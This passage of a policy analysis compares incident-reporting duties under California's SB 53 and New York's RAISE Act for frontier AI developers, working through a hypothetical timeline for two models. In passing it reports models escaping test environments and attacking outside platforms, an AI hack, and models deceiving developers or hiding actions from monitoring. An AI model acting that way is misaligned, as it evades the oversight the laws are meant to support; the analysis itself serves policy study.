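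People who are about to use a model need information about it on the day it is released. Internal use has no release date, and a model can be stolen or do damage inside the company long before launch, so the law requires reports on internal use at regular intervals. The framework sets out a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models, so reviewing it once a year is probably enough.

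Emergencies need faster reporting than any of these allow. If developers reported incidents only in their quarterly summaries, the average delay would be about 45 days. The 15-day limit, which runs from discovery, caps the delay for every incident.

A missing incident report is as hard to notice as a missing Form 8-K, but SB 53 offers two partial remedies. Members of the public can also report incidents, although the state is required to review only the reports from developers. The law also protects employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

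### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

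Only the fourth category of incident can apply before anyone has been harmed. Late amendments narrowed some of the others to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, even though the thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for years.

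The definition also did not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year, the July 2026 hack by an OpenAI model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage does not fit the definition's first three categories, and the fourth covers only deception of the model's own developer.

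One argument for a narrow definition is that officials may neglect reports that are mostly trivial, as investors did with the early Form 8-K. But the state government has counted only "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside platforms, few enough that an office could read a report on each.

### What New York does differently

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act copies most of California's wording, including the definition of an incident, but differs in several ways that affect reporting.

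| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Alternative schedule for internal summaries | The developer specifies it | The state must agree to it |
| Register of large developers | Not required | Public list, with renewal every two years |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
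| State's first incident report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The incident deadlines can be more than 12 days apart because the two reporting periods may start on different days. Suppose that on 3 June a developer finds strong signs that an internal model has been hiding its actions from monitoring, and confirms this on 20 June. Under New York's *Reporting* section (New York State Senate, 2026), the signs could be enough for a "reasonable belief", so the report would be due on 6 June. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 June, so its report would be due on 5 July, 29 days after the New York deadline. An early report will contain more mistakes, but both states let developers amend it.

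The register should make missing summaries easier to notice, because the state will know which companies ought to send them. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows fines of $1,000 a day for developers that fail to register and requires large developers to pay for the office that supervises them. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), that office can consider adding reporting duties, so it may be able to fill some gaps without a new act.

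The penalties are small in both states. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is far larger.

### Models M and N

Suppose M and N are frontier models made by a large developer that sends California its internal summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter.

| Event | What SB 53 requires | When anyone outside hears |
|---|---|---|
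| M launches, 10 January | Transparency report | The public, by 10 January |
| M retrained, 12 March | Probably nothing | No date |
| N in internal use, from 1 May | Summary of any risk assessment | The state, by 30 June |
| M given new tools, 15 May | Transparency report, if the developer's framework treats this as a substantial modification | The public, by 15 May, or no date |
| Faulty update to M, 3–7 June | Nothing | No date |
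| N launches, 25 July | Transparency report | The public, by 25 July |

The results would have been the same under New York's act if it had been in force in 2026 and the developer had kept to the same quarterly schedule.

The June fault, in which M endorsed users' delusions, is not a critical safety incident on any natural reading of either law. Nobody stole the model, and it did not deceive its developer. Even if the fault had contributed to more than 50 deaths, it would not have counted as a catastrophic risk, because endorsing delusions is not one of the three kinds of conduct that make a risk catastrophic. The closest fit is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, since neither law defines loss of control. But M behaved as the update had trained it to, and the developer was able to withdraw the update within four days. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have had to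 report the fault if it had seriously harmed even one person.

A failure closer to the laws' purpose could also go unreported. If M's filter against weapons questions had stopped working for the same four days but nobody had exploited it, neither law would have required an incident report, because no harm followed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version of the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 also covered the critical failure of technical controls if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that version, a developer that discovered the failure on 7 June might have had to report it by 10 June.

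California would learn of N 25 days before launch, whereas the EU's AI Office might receive no report on it until launch day. But this depends on the developer having assessed N, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" and does not directly require a new assessment each quarter. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must follow that framework. If it has promised to assess each new model before staff use it, N should appear in the June summary. If its promise is vaguer, the state might receive nothing about N.

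### Who decides what "substantially modified" means?

Neither law defines the phrase. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The EU's Code gives examples of material changes, including new tools, but a developer in California could argue that adding tools does not modify the model itself.

The developer must publish its definition of which changes require a report, and can be fined for ignoring it. Outsiders could more easily argue that a report was missing if the definition were precise, such as any further training that raises a score on a weapons test by five points, than if the developer promised only to report "significant" changes. To catch small changes that add up, the definition should compare each update with the last version the developer reported on.

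A developer can also change its definition. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it seems able to change the definition first and explain later. If M's developer had loosened its definition on 10 May, it could have added the tools on 15 May without a report and waited until 9 June to publish the new framework and its justification. By then, people would have been using the tools for more than three weeks.

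### Confidential summaries on a flexible schedule

The public cannot read the summaries of internal risk, because both states exempt them from public records requests and restrict which officials may see them. According to the committee analysis of SB 53, earlier drafts would have made these assessments public. Secrecy makes it safer for a developer to be frank, as it does with the EU's confidential reports.

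California's yearly report is required to cover only incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, so it will not fill the gap. If the first report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing happened, companies failed to report, or the definition of an incident was too narrow. New York's report can also include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe trends in the internal summaries.

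Neither law specifies what a summary must contain, and Britain's old quarterly reporting rule had the same weakness. If one developer's summary contains test results and another's contains two paragraphs of reassurance, a California official will struggle to compare them or to tell whether either company's risks have grown since the last quarter.

The phrase "another reasonable schedule" gives developers more freedom still. A developer could report whenever staff start using a more capable model, which might be better than reporting quarterly. It could also choose longer gaps. If it sent summaries on 31 March and 30 September, California officials would first hear of model N, 67 days after the public did. With one summary a year, on 31 December, the delay would be 159 days. A yearly schedule would be hard to call reasonable when new models arrive every few weeks, but a six-month one might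 be accepted, particularly if it matched the company's existing risk reports. New York's office can refuse a schedule, but in California the developer only has to notify the state in writing, so an official who disagreed might have to persuade the attorney general to sue.

Outsiders may not even know which schedule a company has chosen. Reports of risk assessments are exempt from California's records law, but a letter that only sets out dates may not count as one, so a journalist might be able to obtain it.

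### The first year in California

There is no official count of what companies have filed, because California's first incident report is not due until January 2027. Publicly visible compliance consists mostly of the system cards that large developers were already publishing. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the office does not appear to have done so publicly by early December 2026.

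The summer's incidents led California to seek stronger rules before it had published any results from the existing ones. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans on 18 September, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026).

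*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It defends the law as a first step meant mainly to produce evidence for later policy. That is a fair defence of a modest law, but it makes the narrow definition of an incident harder to justify, because near misses are some of the most useful evidence a state could collect.

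California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of lawmakers support an urgent start, so new duties in an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would begin in 2028 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Moses gives higher priority to outside evaluators, arguing that companies' own risk reports have underestimated threats and left out important incidents. California has recently passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

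New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it will take effect in 2027.

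### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Moses wrote in November 2026 that the department's AI litigation task force was targeting California's laws, among others.

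An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and in November both states were still carrying out theirs. A court ruling or an act of Congress could end some or all of the reporting duties. The loss would be greatest for internal models. Companies would probably keep publishing system cards at launch, but no other American rule described here requires them to tell a government about models they have not released.

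Under both laws, the state can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still receive copies of the incident reports, while California's law does not require copies.
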